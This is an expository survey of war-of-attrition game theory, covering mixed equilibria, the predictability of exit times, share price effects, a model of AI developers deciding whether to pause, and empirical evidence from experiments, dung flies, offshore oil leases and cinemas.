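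*Mixed Markov-Perfect Equilibria in the Continuous-Time War of Attrition*, published in a journal in 2026, gives a more direct proof. The proof is hard because an average of two Markov strategies need not be Markov. Suppose a firm tosses a coin at the start to decide whether to quit when X first reaches 0.5 or never quit. If the firm is still there after X reaches 0.5, its rival knows it will never quit. The firm's behaviour therefore depends on where X has been, not only on where it is now. Standard fixed-point theorems require averages to stay within the set of strategies, so Décamps and his co-authors use one by Eilenberg and Montgomery that does not. It is still not known whether every equilibrium in continuous time is a limit of equilibria with finitely many levels.

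In that paper's example of a game with a mixed Markov-perfect equilibrium but no pure one, X moves between 0 and 1 without trend. A simplified game of our own shows how a pure equilibrium can fail to exist in such a setting. There is no discounting, and both players get nothing if nobody ever concedes. Player 1 can concede only at X = 0.5, and gets 1 for doing so. Player 2 can concede at 0.25 and get 1, or at 0.75 and get 6. The player who does not concede gets nothing, except that player 1 gets 4 if player 2 concedes at 0.25.

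Player 2 always concedes at 0.75, since no other outcome is as good. The remaining choices go round in a circle:

- If player 2 concedes at 0.25, player 1 should wait at 0.5. X is equally likely to reach 0.25 or 0.75 first, so waiting is worth 2 on average and conceding only 1.
- If player 1 waits at 0.5, player 2 should wait at 0.25. It has a one-in-three chance of reaching 0.75 and getting 6, which is also worth 2.
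- If player 2 waits at 0.25, player 1 gains nothing by waiting and should concede at 0.5.
- If player 1 concedes at 0.5, player 2 can never get from 0.25 to 0.75, so it should concede at 0.25.

There is no equilibrium in pure strategies, but there is one in which player 1 randomises at X = 0.5 and player 2 at X = 0.25, each with a weight of 3 on local time. Player 1's value is then 1 at X = 0.5 and 2 at X = 0.25. If player 2 concedes at 0.25, player 1 gains a further 2, and this gain times the weight is 6. That equals half the difference between the slopes of player 1's value on either side of 0.25, since the value rises by 8 per unit of X below that level and falls by 4 per unit above it. The same rule applies to player 2 at X = 0.5, but with the opposite sign. Player 2's value is 2 there and drops to 0 if player 1 concedes, so its value must have a corner that points downwards.

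In games like this one, players whose behaviour depends only on X have to randomise. In the exit model they do not have to, because there is always a pure equilibrium in which the less enduring firm leaves first. The existence theorems therefore do not imply that real firms in a declining market would randomise.

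## When does the game end, and how well can it be predicted?

A firm's exit is harder to forecast when the firm randomises than when it has a fixed exit threshold, even for an observer who knows the equilibrium and sees everything the firms see. The table compares five versions of the game from that observer's point of view.

| Version | When the game ends | Who concedes | What the observer can foresee |
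|---|---|---|---|
| Known payoffs, pure strategies | At the start | One particular player | Everything |
| Known payoffs, both players randomise | After a random delay | Either player | The odds for any week, but not the date or the loser |
| Random payoffs, pure thresholds | When the market first falls to a certain level, if it ever does | One particular player | The loser and the level, and the date only as the market nears that level |
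| Random payoffs, regular mixing | At a random moment while the market is within a range | Either player | The current odds, but not the date or the loser |
| Random payoffs, singular mixing | On one of many visits to a level, or on falling to a lower one | Either player | The level at which each firm might leave, but not the visit on which the randomising firm will |

To predict when the game ends, an observer needs to know both the payoffs and which equilibrium the players are in, because most of these games have several equilibria.

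With pure thresholds, all the uncertainty comes from the market. Nobody can know the exit date in advance, but observers can see the market approach the threshold before a firm exits. When a firm randomises, its exit can surprise even someone who has watched the market continuously.

### Constant stopping rates

In the example where the players value the prize at 10 and 5, they concede at a combined rate of 0.3 per week. If neither leaves at the start, the contest is still going after t weeks with probability e^(−0.3t). Half of such contests end within 2.3 weeks (ln(2)/0.3), and 95 per cent end within 10 weeks (ln(20)/0.3).

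For a contest that has already lasted s weeks, the probability that it lasts at least t more is

e^(−0.3(s + t)) / e^(−0.3s) = e^(−0.3t)

How long a contest has already lasted does not affect how much longer it is likely to last. Only one contest in twenty reaches week 10, but half of those that do last at least another 2.3 weeks, and one in twenty lasts at least another ten. An observer who always forecasts the median remaining time will be wrong by 2.3 weeks on average, whether they make the forecast on the first day or in the tenth week.

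This depends on the rate being constant. In the earlier example of a 100-week licence, the stopping rates rise as the licence runs out, so a contest still going in week 60 has 20 weeks left on average, compared with 50 at the start.

Past waiting is uninformative only if the observer also knows the rate. Otherwise, it helps predict the time left, even though each contest is memoryless. Suppose that half of all contests end at a combined rate of 0.3 per week and half at 0.1, and the observer cannot tell which kind this one is. At the start, the expected length is 6.7 weeks. If the contest is still going after ten weeks, the chance that it is a slow one has risen to 88 per cent, and the expected time left is 9.2 weeks.

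Stubborn players also create a chance that the contest will never end. If each player in the 10-against-5 example has a 1 per cent chance of being stubborn, the combined rate stays at 0.3 until week 23 and then drops to zero, because only stubborn players remain. If the contest is still going in week 5, the chance that it will never end is 0.4 per cent. If it is still going in week 20, the chance is 40 per cent, and an observer should expect it to end within about three weeks or not at all.

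### Exits that give warning

When payoffs move at random, the game may never end. The two firms in the exit model can sell their assets for 0.97 and 1. If the market starts at X = 0.8, then in the simplest pure equilibrium firm 2, the less enduring firm, leaves when X first falls to 0.551.

The probability that this ever happens comes from a transformation of X that has no trend. For a geometric Brownian motion with growth b and volatility σ, this is X^(−k), where

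k = 2b/σ² − 1

With b = 0.15 and σ = 0.3, k is 2.33. If X starts at x and either falls to y or grows without limit, X^(−k) ends at y^(−k) or at zero. Its average must equal its starting value, so the probability of reaching y is

(y/x)^k = (0.551/0.8)^2.33 ≈ 0.42

In the other 58 per cent of cases, the market grows and the firms share it for ever. *Mixed-Strategy Equilibria in the War of Attrition under Uncertainty* gives the corresponding transformation, the scale function, for any diffusion.

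With a period of ten years, half of the exits that happen come within 17 years, but the average is 36 years because some markets decline only after conditions have been good for a long time. More volatility can make exit certain. If σ were above about 0.55, k would be negative, and X would eventually fall to any given level even though its average kept growing.

From X = 0.8, the observer can say little about the date. The forecast improves as the market gets worse:

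| Profit X compared with the threshold | Chance of exit within a month | Chance of exit within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 45% above (X = 0.8) | Practically zero | 0.005% |
| 10% above | 0.04% | 28% |
| 1% above | 71% | 91% |

Probability theorists call an exit time like this predictable. Before the exit, X must come within 1 per cent of the threshold, then within 0.1 per cent, and so on. The times at which it first does so give advance warning of the exit, and they converge to the exit time.

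In the regular equilibrium between equal firms, no such series of warnings exists, so an exit on any particular day is a surprise. At X = 0.4, each firm concedes at a rate of 16 per cent a year, and the chance that either leaves in the coming month is less than 3 per cent.

Models of corporate default also differ in whether the ending can be predicted. Jarrow and Protter (2004), in *Structural Versus Reduced Form Models*, attribute the difference to information. A modeller who knows as much as the firm's manager about its assets and liabilities can usually predict the default time, while one who knows only what the market knows cannot. Better information would therefore remove the surprise in default models, but not in a war of attrition with complete information, where the date depends on randomising that has not happened yet. If the randomising represents a valuation that only the firm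 knows, however, the exit surprises outsiders but not the firm's managers.

### Both kinds of exit in one equilibrium

In the singular equilibrium, firm 1 may leave whenever X is at 0.534, and firm 2 leaves for certain when X falls to 0.410. If X starts at 0.534, the game can go one of three ways: firm 1 leaves, X falls to 0.410 and firm 2 leaves, or X rises and never returns to 0.534. Each outcome occurs at a constant rate per unit of local time at 0.534.

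- Firm 1 concedes at the rate a_1 = 7.8.
- X leaves upwards for good at the rate k/(2 × 0.534) = 2.18.
- X falls to 0.410 at the rate 2.18/((0.534/0.410)^k − 1), which is about 2.55.

Dividing each by the total gives a 62 per cent chance that firm 1 concedes first, a 20 per cent chance that firm 2 does, and a 17 per cent chance that neither ever concedes.

If the market starts at X = 0.8, it first has to fall to 0.534, which it does with probability 39 per cent. The table compares the outcomes with those of other equilibria. The last row is for two identical firms with a liquidation value of 1. Its figures come from solving numerically for the chance that neither firm ever leaves.

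| Equilibrium, starting from X = 0.8 | Firm 1 concedes first | Firm 2 concedes first | Neither ever concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 2 leaves at 0.551 | 0% | 42% | 58% |
| Firm 1 leaves at 0.534 | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| Singular mixing | 24% | 8% | 68% |
| Regular mixing, identical firms | 13% | 13% | 74% |

Randomising makes the game less likely to end at all, because it gives the market time to recover before any firm leaves. In the singular equilibrium, firm 1, the more enduring firm, is three times as likely as firm 2 to concede.

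Three quarters of the exits in this equilibrium are therefore surprises. An observer can rule out firm 1's exit while X is away from 0.534. The chance that firm 1 will leave within a month is highest when X equals 0.534, and even then it is only 8.5 per cent. But an observer gets as much warning of firm 2's exit as of an exit in a pure equilibrium.

### What share prices would show

Décamps and colleagues use this difference to make predictions about share prices. They assume that both firms' shares trade freely and that shareholders care only about average returns. Each firm's share price then equals its equilibrium value.

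If investors can see an exit coming, its effect is already in the price when it happens. A surprise makes the survivor's price jump.

| Exit | Survivor's price just before | Survivor's price just after |
|---|---|---|
| Pure equilibrium, firm 2 leaves at 0.551 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| Singular equilibrium, firm 2 leaves at 0.410 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| Singular equilibrium, firm 1 leaves at 0.534 | 1.25 | 1.65 |
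| Regular equilibrium, one of two equal firms leaves at 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.54 |

In the singular equilibrium, while both firms are still in the market, their prices move in opposite directions between X = 0.41 and X = 0.63, although both firms earn exactly the same profit at every moment. As X rises from 0.41 to 0.534, firm 2's price rises and firm 1's falls. As X rises further to 0.63, firm 1's price rises again and firm 2's falls to 1.14. Above 0.63, the contest affects prices less than the state of the market does, and both prices rise with X.

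The volatilities also move in opposite directions. Firm 2's price fluctuates most when X is near 0.534 and hardly at all when X is near 0.410, while the reverse is true of firm 1's price.

Décamps and colleagues connect these patterns to technical analysis, which means forecasting prices from charts of past prices. Technical analysts look for a "resistance level", where rising prices tend to turn down, and a "support level", where falling prices tend to turn up. Someone who saw only the chart of firm 2's share price would find resistance at 1.25, because the price turns down each time X reaches 0.534 and firm 1 stays.

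Firm 2's price can break through 1.25 in two ways. It rises through smoothly if the market improves until X passes about 0.78, and it jumps straight to 1.65 if firm 1 leaves. The jump fits technical analysts' frequent remark that prices break resistance levels decisively. The price also has a support level at 1.14. It can fall below that level only after first climbing to 1.25, because X has to pass through 0.534 on the way down.

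Selling borrowed firm 2 shares at 1.25 and buying them back after the fall yields no profit on average. Traders who do this make a small gain nearly every time but lose 0.40 per share if firm 1 leaves before they buy the shares back. The pattern can therefore persist even when every investor knows about it.

Opposite movements in the two firms' share prices would be weak evidence for this equilibrium on their own, because rivals' share prices also move apart when customers switch from one firm to the other. The model excludes such switching by giving both firms the same profit. A more distinctive pattern would be share prices that move apart in a poor market and together in a good one, with a jump in one firm's price when its rival leaves.

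### Delay without randomising

In Gieczewski's model, contests can last a long time in pure strategies because conditions shift in favour of one player and against the other. In the exit model, X measures the size of a market, so a change in X helps or hurts both firms. Gieczewski's state θ is more like the firms' market shares. When θ rises, player 1's cost of fighting goes up and player 2's goes down.

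The game then has a single equilibrium. Player 1 concedes when θ rises to an upper threshold, and player 2 concedes when it falls to a lower one. Gieczewski calls the range between the thresholds the disputed region. There, each player strictly prefers to keep fighting because θ may still move in its favor.

In one example, two players value the prize at 10. Player 1 pays 1 + θ per week and player 2 pays 1 − θ. The state θ starts at zero and has no trend, and its weekly changes have a standard deviation of 0.05. Without discounting, Gieczewski's equations put the thresholds at about −0.078 and 0.078. Player 1 therefore gives up when its weekly cost reaches 1.078 and its rival's has fallen to 0.922. This small cost disadvantage alone would be a poor reason to abandon a prize of 10, but θ is now far from the rival's threshold, and player 1 would have to pay for a long time before θ could reach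 it.

The contest lasts 2.4 weeks on average, about half as long as in the mixed equilibrium with constant costs of 1. Each player expects a payoff of about 2.6 instead of zero, so fighting uses up roughly half of the prize instead of all of it.

The observer can forecast the winner from the current state θ, since player 1's chance of winning falls linearly from one at the lower threshold to zero at the upper. When θ is halfway between the middle and a player's own threshold, that player has a one-in-four chance of winning. The observer can also see the end approaching, because θ has to reach the edge of the disputed region before the game ends.

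In the classic game, the stopping rate is constant, so a contest is more likely to end in its first half-week than in any later one. In this example, θ needs time to reach a threshold, so only 5 per cent of contests end in the first half-week, compared with 18 per cent in the second and 17 per cent in the third. Gieczewski suggests using this hump in the distribution to tell the two models apart in data.

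He also proposes a test based on disclosure. Publishing both firms' accounts could end a price war at once if it continues because each firm is trying to look stronger than it is, but would have no effect if it continues because neither firm knows how the market will develop.

The equilibrium is unique because the two players' thresholds cannot both shift in the same direction. If both moved to higher values of θ, player 1 would face higher costs throughout the disputed region and would no longer be willing to hold out to its new threshold. The argument requires that the state not tend to drift back towards the middle, and that each player have some extreme states in which it would rather fight than concede whatever the other does. For example, a firm with a large enough market share might be profitable even during a price war. Gieczewski acknowledges that the second condition is less plausible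 for an army besieging a city, but he gets much the same result if a player in a bad enough state is forced out.

A larger prize or a lower cost makes a player more likely to win, the opposite of what happens in the mixed equilibrium with known payoffs. If θ moves very slowly, the disputed region shrinks almost to a point, and the player with the lower cost relative to its prize wins immediately. Evenly matched players still fight and lose half of the prize.

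Gieczewski also lets players give up part of the prize and fight on for the rest. A partial concession helps the player who makes it only if it reduces the opponent's incentive to fight by more than it reduces the player's own. It never helps when the prize is a sum of money, but it may help when the prize is territory and the two sides care most about different parts of it.

### When the other side learns late

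In all these versions, players see a concession the moment it happens. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study firms that learn of a concession late, with AI development as the motivating case. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, but Anthropic's Dario Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

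In the model, two firms advance a technology at a constant speed until they stop, and a firm that has stopped cannot restart. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster may occur that ends both firms' profits for good. If both stop before a disaster, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

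A firm that stops alone therefore leaves the danger in place and gives its rival a lead. Once the technology is dangerous enough, each firm would like both to stop but would rather not stop first.

If firms see each other's stops immediately, they never go beyond a ceiling, the point where the percentage gain in profit from advancing further no longer exceeds the risk of disaster, even for a firm whose rival has stopped level with it. At the ceiling, each firm knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and stop at once, so neither has a reason to continue.

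Now suppose that when one firm stops, its rival learns of it only after a random lag averaging 1/ω. During the lag the rival keeps advancing, the stopped firm's profit shrinks, and the disaster may still happen. If detection is slow enough, stopping first is not worthwhile, and there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

Fudenberg and Koh work out an example in which a firm's profit grows at the rate α as its own technology advances and shrinks at the rate β as its rival's does. The disaster rate is a constant λ, greater than α, so the ceiling is at zero and the firms should stop at once. With a discount rate r, racing for ever is an equilibrium when ω is below

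ω̄ = rα/(λ − α + β)

The parameters are r = 0.1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and λ = 1. If we read these as rates per year, a race leads to disaster after one year on average. The table gives the value of each outcome to a firm, as a multiple of the firm's current annual profit.

| What happens | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 10 |
| Both race for ever | 1.18 |
| The firm stops now and its rival never finds out | 0.74 |

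The formula gives ω̄ = 1/15, so racing for ever is an equilibrium only if detection takes more than 15 years on average. The lag has to be that long because a joint stop is worth so much more than a race that even a small chance of the rival noticing in time makes it worthwhile to stop first. A more dangerous technology makes endless racing harder to sustain, since it lowers the value of racing by more than the value of stopping. Racing for ever is never the only equilibrium in this version of the game, because the firms could still stop together.

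When detection is faster, the firms play a war of attrition beyond the ceiling. The prize for outlasting the rival is the extra profit earned before the rival's stop becomes known, so it shrinks in proportion to the lag. The cost of continuing together does not shrink, so the stopping rate, which is the cost divided by the prize, grows in proportion to ω. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the expected overshoot beyond the ceiling is at most of the order of 1/ω in every equilibrium, if detection is fast enough and neither the risk nor the damage from a rival's progress becomes extreme as the technology advances.

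The guarantee is loose for realistic lags. With the numbers above, it applies only if the average lag is less than about 19 days. The average overshoot is guaranteed to be at most 23 weeks for a lag of one week, and at most 16 days for a lag of one day. The actual overshoot may be much smaller.

Faster detection can also do harm if each firm suspects that the other is stubborn. If each believes there is only an 8 per cent chance that its rival is flexible, the possible outcomes in the same example are as follows.

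| Average time to detect a stop | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 2.3 to 4 years | Flexible firms may stop together at the start, or race for ever |
| 7 months to 2.3 years | Every firm races for ever |
| Less than 7 months | Racing for ever is no longer an equilibrium |

When detection is slow, a flexible firm that is supposed to stop at the start gains little by waiting to check that its rival has stopped, because the news takes years to arrive. When detection is faster, the firm would rather wait and check, so the plan to stop together fails. Stopping first and relying on a flexible rival to follow becomes worthwhile only when detection is faster still. If the chance that the rival is flexible is below about 5 per cent, stopping first is not worthwhile at any speed of detection.

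These results depend on stopping being permanent. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets firms pause and resume, while safety research advances at its own steady pace and disaster threatens only when the leading firm is ahead of that research. A firm that pauses no longer gives up the contest, so the game is no longer a war of attrition. Firms can keep pace with safety research because each expects that if it starts racing, the other will too. Of these two patterns, only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low, both are at intermediate risk, and only keeping pace is when the risk is high. If firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, the lag again makes restraint harder, because a firm that starts racing can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

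## Do people, animals and firms stop at the predicted rates?

A mixed equilibrium allows a contest of any length, so no single contest can refute it. Testing it requires evidence from many contests, or from how players respond when payoffs change. The table compares three accounts of contests with constant costs.

| | Known payoffs, both players randomise | Private valuations | Known payoffs, weaker player usually leaves at once |
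|---|---|---|---|
| Length of contests | Exponential | Nearly exponential if valuations are close together | Mostly zero |
| Total spending | The value of the prize, for equal players | Less than the value of the prize | Little |
| A player with higher costs | Stops at the same rate | Stops sooner | Is more likely to leave at once |
| A player whose rival has higher costs | Stops sooner | Does not react, because the rival's costs are hidden | Is less likely to leave at once |

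Contest length is the easiest of these to measure, but it is a poor way to distinguish the first two accounts. Pooling contests that have high and low stopping rates also makes the rate seem to fall over time, even if it is constant within each contest. The effect of a player's own costs on its stopping rate is a better test, but the observer has to know those costs.

An observer who cannot see private valuations can look for randomisation by watching the same player in many contests. A player with a fixed valuation should stop at about the same date against each new opponent, while a randomising player's stopping dates should vary. But if the player's valuation changes between contests for unrecorded reasons, the dates will vary even without randomisation, and the observer cannot tell the two cases apart.

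### Experiments with private costs

In *Less fighting than expected*, Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2008) ran wars of attrition and all-pay auctions with 282 people in Mannheim. Two players competed for a prize of 100 points, worth half a euro. In the largest set of sessions, a computer drew each player's cost per second from the range 2.2 to 4.4 points, and players saw only their own cost until the round ended. Most people played 24 rounds.

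In the symmetric equilibrium of this game, a player with cost c stays for

t(c) = (P/a) ln[(b − a)c / ((c − a)b)]

seconds, where P is the prize and a and b are the lowest and highest possible costs. A player with a cost of 2.75 should hold out for 42 seconds, one with 3.3 for 18 seconds and one with 3.85 for only 7. The formula implies that the two players together spend about 81 points on average. They keep the other 19 because players with low costs can profit from their advantage.

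In the live version, 188 people played against a clock that ran until one player in a pair pressed a button. Players with higher costs gave up sooner, as the equilibrium predicts, but on average people stayed about 18 per cent less time than predicted and bid 21 per cent less. If spending fell in proportion to their bids, the two players together used up roughly 64 points of the prize instead of 81.

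This shortfall surprised Hörisch and Kirchkamp, because most earlier experiments with first-price all-pay auctions had found people bidding too much. It did not shrink with practice or depend on whether people met the same opponent six times in a row or a new one each round, which makes collusion an unlikely explanation. Risk aversion is a more plausible one, because in their model it makes every player leave earlier.

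Another 50 people played a version in which they entered in advance the maximum number of seconds they would stay. They stayed for about 8 per cent less time than predicted, but the difference could be due to chance. The evidence that a visible clock makes people leave sooner is weak, because the margins of error for the two versions overlap widely, and Hörisch and Kirchkamp cannot explain why it would have that effect.

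In *War of Attrition* (2010; published in *Economic Inquiry* in 2013), Oprea, Wilson and Zillante found behaviour much closer to the theory. Their 190 subjects each played 20 rounds in pairs, making 1,900 contests (the paper gives 3,800 because it counts each contest once per player). Each player received 100 points a second while both were in the market, and a player left alone received 400. Each also had a private cost per second. The round had a 1 per cent chance of ending every second.

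Costs ranged from 95 to 405 in half the sessions and from 40 to 460 in the other half. A player whose cost is below 100 makes a profit even with a rival in the market and is therefore stubborn. About 2 per cent of players are stubborn with the narrow range and 14 per cent with the wide one, and their presence leaves only one symmetric equilibrium.

A player with a cost of 250 loses 150 points a second while sharing the market. Winning is worth 150 points a second for the 100 seconds that a round is expected to continue, or 15,000 in all. The player should therefore leave once the rival's stopping rate has fallen to 1 per cent a second (150/15,000). In equilibrium, this happens after 30 seconds with the narrow range of costs and after 23 seconds with the wide one, where a rival who is still there is more likely to be stubborn.

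Oprea and colleagues analysed the last ten rounds of each session, leaving out those that ended before the predicted exit time. The player with the higher cost left first in 76 per cent of contests, the other player left first in 18 per cent, and time ran out in the remaining 6 per cent. The median gap between actual and predicted exit times was zero. As predicted, contests ended sooner with the wide range of costs. It made no measurable difference whether the instructions presented the cost as a loss from staying or as income available outside the market.

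The order of exit is a weak test because, as Oprea and colleagues point out, any rule of thumb that makes players with higher costs leave earlier would produce it. The timing is a stronger test, but a median gap of zero is compatible with many people leaving much too early and many much too late. The penalty for leaving at the wrong time was also small. Most of the median exit times in their data, including some well off the predicted curve, would have reduced a player's payoff by less than 5 per cent of the best possible payoff.

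*Fight or Flight*, by van Leeuwen, Offerman and van de Ven, studies a war of attrition in which players can attack as well as wait or flee. Each player knows only their own strength and earns a bonus if the rival flees without a battle. For intermediate bonuses, the theory predicts that weaker players will flee before the others attack. The experiment supported the main predictions, although some players attacked when they would have done better not to.

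In all three experiments, people knew something about themselves that their opponents did not. They used this information, in the market experiment almost as well as the equilibrium requires. The results cannot show whether the same people would have randomised without it.

### Experiments with known payoffs

In an experiment by Bilodeau, Childs and Mestelman (2004), groups of three players who knew one another's costs waited for someone to volunteer for a task that would benefit them all. The game has only one subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which a particular player volunteers at once. Oprea and colleagues report that this player volunteered only 41 per cent of the time, not much more than the third expected from picking a volunteer at random. According to Hörisch and Kirchkamp, people also held out for substantially longer than the theory predicts.

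This delay counts against the prediction of immediate exit when that prediction depends on players reasoning backwards from the end of the game. It is not evidence for a mixed equilibrium, because players can also delay by mistake or because they resent always being the one who has to pay.

Hawk–Dove, a related game, gives better evidence that groups of people can reach a mixed equilibrium. In it, each of two players chooses between fighting for a prize and giving way. *Separating the Hawks from the Doves* reports an experiment in which people played Hawk–Dove continuously for 120 seconds at a time. When the experimenters matched everyone within a single population, play converged closely to the symmetric mixed equilibrium. When they divided the same people into two populations and matched across them, play moved towards a pure equilibrium in which one side did much better than the other.

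This is what evolutionary theory predicts for players with and without distinct roles. The two-population result is more relevant to firms such as Sky and BSB. Even in the single population, an overall proportion of fighting that matches the prediction does not prove that anyone was randomising, because some people may have fought nearly all the time and others hardly ever, as in Maynard Smith's second interpretation of a mixed strategy.

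### Dung flies

In *Dung Fly Struggles* (1980), Parker and Thompson knew of no earlier attempt to test the model by estimating what animals gain and lose in a contest. Male dung flies gather around fresh cow droppings, mate with arriving females and guard them while they lay eggs. Another male may try to take the female, which sometimes leads to a pushing match. Parker and Thompson timed 69 of these struggles in the field. The struggles lasted 28 seconds on average, and their lengths fitted an exponential distribution.

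The fit breaks down when the struggles are separated by stage and winner. If both males stop at constant rates, the length of a struggle is unrelated to who wins it. But among struggles while the female was laying, those won by the attacker lasted 38 seconds on average and those won by the holder lasted 25. Leaving out one struggle of more than four minutes reduces the holders' average to 13 seconds. The lengths of the attackers' 14 wins did not fit an exponential distribution either, though the sample is small.

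The holder won 52 of the 69 struggles, which is hard to reconcile with the crossed rates. Parker and Thompson estimated the value of winning in eggs fertilised. During mating, a female was worth about the same to both males, so each should have won half the time, but the holder won 29 of 32 struggles. During laying, she was worth 12 to 15 eggs to the holder and 3 to 9 to the attacker. With equal costs, their estimates imply that the holder should have won 20 to 38 per cent of these struggles, but he won 62 per cent. Allowing for lower costs from the holder's better position makes the discrepancy larger, because in a mixed equilibrium a player with lower costs wins less often.

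The males also seem to have put too little into their struggles. In equilibrium, each should use up half the value of the prize on average. A male finds about 0.23 eggs' worth of mating opportunities a minute by searching, and Parker and Thompson assumed that struggling uses between 5 and 100 times as much energy as searching. For a female attacked during mating, the average struggle matches this prediction only if struggling uses about 70 times as much. They thought the true figure was probably towards the lower end of their range. If it is 10, each male uses up the equivalent of about one egg in an average struggle over a female worth 22 eggs.

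In 92 to 93 per cent of attacks, the attacker withdraws without a struggle, typically after about a second. That fits the account in which the weaker side leaves at once, if possession makes the holder stronger. Struggles usually begin when something unusual, such as the pair toppling over, lets the attacker touch the female.

Parker and Thompson suggest that the two males then find out during the struggle which of them is stronger. Sigurjónsdóttir and Parker later found, in *Dung fly struggles*, that the attacker is almost always the larger male. A small attacker presumably has little to gain from persisting, while a large one may be able to overcome the holder's better position. Each male's estimate of his chances changes as they push, so the males are neither randomising nor acting on private valuations that stay fixed throughout the contest.

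### Whose strength determines the length of a fight?

Biologists now often use "war of attrition" to mean a model in which animals don't randomise. *Agonistic display or courtship behavior?*, a review of butterfly contests, defines it as a model in which an animal retreats once the costs of its own actions reach a threshold. In the rival "sequential assessment" model, an animal retreats when it recognises that it is weaker than its opponent.

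Researchers tell such models apart by correlating the length of contests with traits of the loser and the winner. The meta-analysis *Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?* collects data of this kind. The same comparison can test the mixed equilibrium. If each animal follows its own threshold, the loser's strength should affect contest length more than the winner's, because the loser ends the contest. If both know each other's payoffs and randomise, the combined stopping rate is c_1/v_1 + c_2/v_2, so a change in either animal's ratio affects the length in the same way, whichever of them loses.

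An experiment with female stalk-eyed flies does not clearly support thresholds. *Condition, not eyespan, predicts contest outcome in female stalk-eyed flies, Teleopsis dalmanni* reports that females fought for longer when a better larval diet had put them in better condition, and that the opponent's diet had no detectable effect. These results fit thresholds, but better condition did not lengthen fights consistently. When both flies had had the same diet, the best-fed pairs fought longest, the worst-fed came next and the middle group fought for the shortest time. Also, finding a significant effect of a female's own diet but not of her opponent's is not enough to show that the two effects differ.

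### Oil leases

Oil companies can play a war of attrition over information. A company with drilling rights to part of the seabed can learn from a neighbour's well whether a well of its own is likely to be dry, so each would like the other to drill first. Drilling is then equivalent to conceding. Hendricks and Porter (1996), in *The Timing and Incidence of Exploratory Drilling on Offshore Wildcat Tracts*, studied 2,255 leases in the Gulf of Mexico that the US government sold between 1954 and 1979. A company that had not started exploring within five years lost its lease.

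They model two neighbouring leases in quarters of a year, about the time it takes to drill a well. Let V be the expected profit from drilling now, W the expected profit from deciding after seeing the neighbour's result, and β the discount factor for one quarter. A company is indifferent if its neighbour drills in each quarter with probability

q = (1 − β)V / (β(W − V))

Hendricks and Porter put V at 3.65 million dollars and the interest rate at 1 per cent a quarter, so a quarter's delay costs about 37,000 dollars. A well costs 1.5 million dollars and is dry half the time, so seeing the neighbour's result first is worth about 750,000 dollars. Dividing the cost of delay by this amount gives a drilling probability of about 5 per cent a quarter. There is a 15 per cent chance that neither company drills until the last quarter, when both do.

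Companies did rush to drill near the end of their leases. In areas with more than 20 leases, they drilled the following share of the remaining leases in each year.

| Year of lease | Share of remaining leases drilled |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32% |
| 2 | 23% |
| 3 | 15% |
| 4 | 17% |
| 5 | 30% |

Areas with fewer leases had a similar pattern. Overall, companies let 24 per cent of leases expire without drilling.

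In the two-lease model, the drilling rate is constant until the last quarter, but the actual rate halved over the first three years. Hendricks and Porter point out that this does not contradict the model, because the leases differed. Companies drilled the most promising ones immediately, and those not worth drilling made up a growing share of the rest. For the same reason, the decline is not evidence that companies randomised.

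The late rush is more informative, but a company without neighbours might also wait until its lease was about to expire. Lin (2019) says neighbours' information may add to the option value of waiting, but does not describe it as the only reason to wait. For example, a company might hope for a higher oil price, although Hendricks and Porter note that real prices were almost constant for most of their sample.

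They also compare the data with a plan in which companies coordinate. Companies following such a plan would never delay the first well in a two-lease area beyond the second quarter, and they would stop drilling early in small areas. Drilling continued into the fifth year in 23 of the 30 areas with more than 20 leases, but it had usually stopped by then in areas with ten or fewer. Companies with few neighbours may therefore have coordinated.

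They found less delay where some companies held many more leases than others. A company with many leases cannot credibly threaten to wait for its neighbour, because it needs the results of its own first well to decide about the others. Inequality leads to early concession here too, though for a different reason than in the arguments about stubborn players.

Companies were also more likely to drill early if they had bid more for the lease. In the mixed equilibrium, each company's drilling rate depends on its neighbour's payoffs, so a valuable lease should instead make the neighbour drill sooner. But valuable leases tend to lie close together, so a high bid for one lease partly reflects the value of those around it. Owners of very promising leases also have no reason to wait for a neighbour to drill first.

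The drilling dates cannot show whether companies randomised. Hendricks and Porter expect companies to have kept some private information after the auction, and they note that models with such information produce similar patterns of delay. They use this similarity to justify the mixed equilibrium, because models with private information usually have only one equilibrium, which resembles the mixed one.

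### Cinemas

Takahashi (2013), in *Estimating a War of Attrition*, studied American cinemas after television began to take away their audiences. His data cover 9,768 cinemas in 2,606 counties. Between 1949 and 1955, 1,836 of these cinemas closed. About 10 per cent closed in counties that started with one cinema, 14 per cent in those with two and 15 per cent in those with three. In counties where two or more closed, the first two closures were usually less than two years apart.

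He assumes that each cinema knows what it would gain by closing but not what its competitors would gain. As in the market experiment, some cinemas may never need to close, which leaves at most one symmetric equilibrium. He then looks for the values that best reproduce the initial number of cinemas and the pattern of closures.

He estimates that competition and private information together delayed closures by an average of 2.7 years, compared with a plan that maximised the cinemas' joint profits. Nearly all of this delay came from cinemas that were still profitable, partly because they took customers from their competitors. The war of attrition, meaning waiting at a loss in the hope that a competitor would close, accounted for only 3.7 per cent of the delay, or about five weeks. In counties with two cinemas, it accounted for eight weeks.

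Falling demand kept these fights short because it raised the cost of waiting and reduced the prize. When Takahashi simulated the same markets with constant demand, cinemas that eventually closed waited at a loss for about a year on average, and for 1.8 years in counties with two cinemas. A low estimate for a shrinking industry is therefore a poor guide to how long firms would fight over a stable one.

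The study cannot test whether cinemas randomise, because private values rule out randomising in its model. For comparison, Takahashi calculates what would happen if everyone knew these values, but he chooses an equilibrium in which cinemas close as soon as they start losing money. Cinemas that knew each other's values and randomised would also have stayed open at a loss, and with this model he would have attributed their delay to something other than randomising.

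Even the five-week estimate depends heavily on the model. The data come from yearbooks that list the cinemas existing in a given year, with no usable list for 1953, so they date each closure only to within a year or two. Takahashi infers the short delay mainly from how many closures came early in the period. If local demand fell faster than his data show, that could also change the number of early closures, and he acknowledges that such differences between counties might explain why closures came close together.
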